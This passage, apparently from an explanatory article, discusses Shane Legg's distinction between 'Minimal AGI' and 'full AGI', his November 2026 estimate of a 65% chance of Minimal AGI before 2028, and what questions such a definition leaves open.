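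Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggests several AGI thresholds with different names. His "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including the achievements of exceptional people. Legg proposed the term "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s to a group of researchers who were looking for a book title. They later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, Huxiu reports.

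On November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Astra was nearly three months old by then. If Legg had been sure that it qualified, his estimate would have been close to 100%, so he evidently doubted that any existing system met even his lower threshold.

Using separate names for AI that matches a typical person and AI that matches an exceptional one removes much of the confusion between Chen's standard and Hassabis's Einstein Test, but it leaves open how reliable a minimal AGI has to be and who counts as "people". Typical adults can learn a new job over several months, so an agent that can't retain what it learns would seem to fail. Many typical adults can't write a computer program, however, so an agent gets no credit under Legg's definition for writing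 excellent ones. Anyone betting on Minimal AGI would still have to specify the tasks, the people to compare it with and the number of failures allowed.
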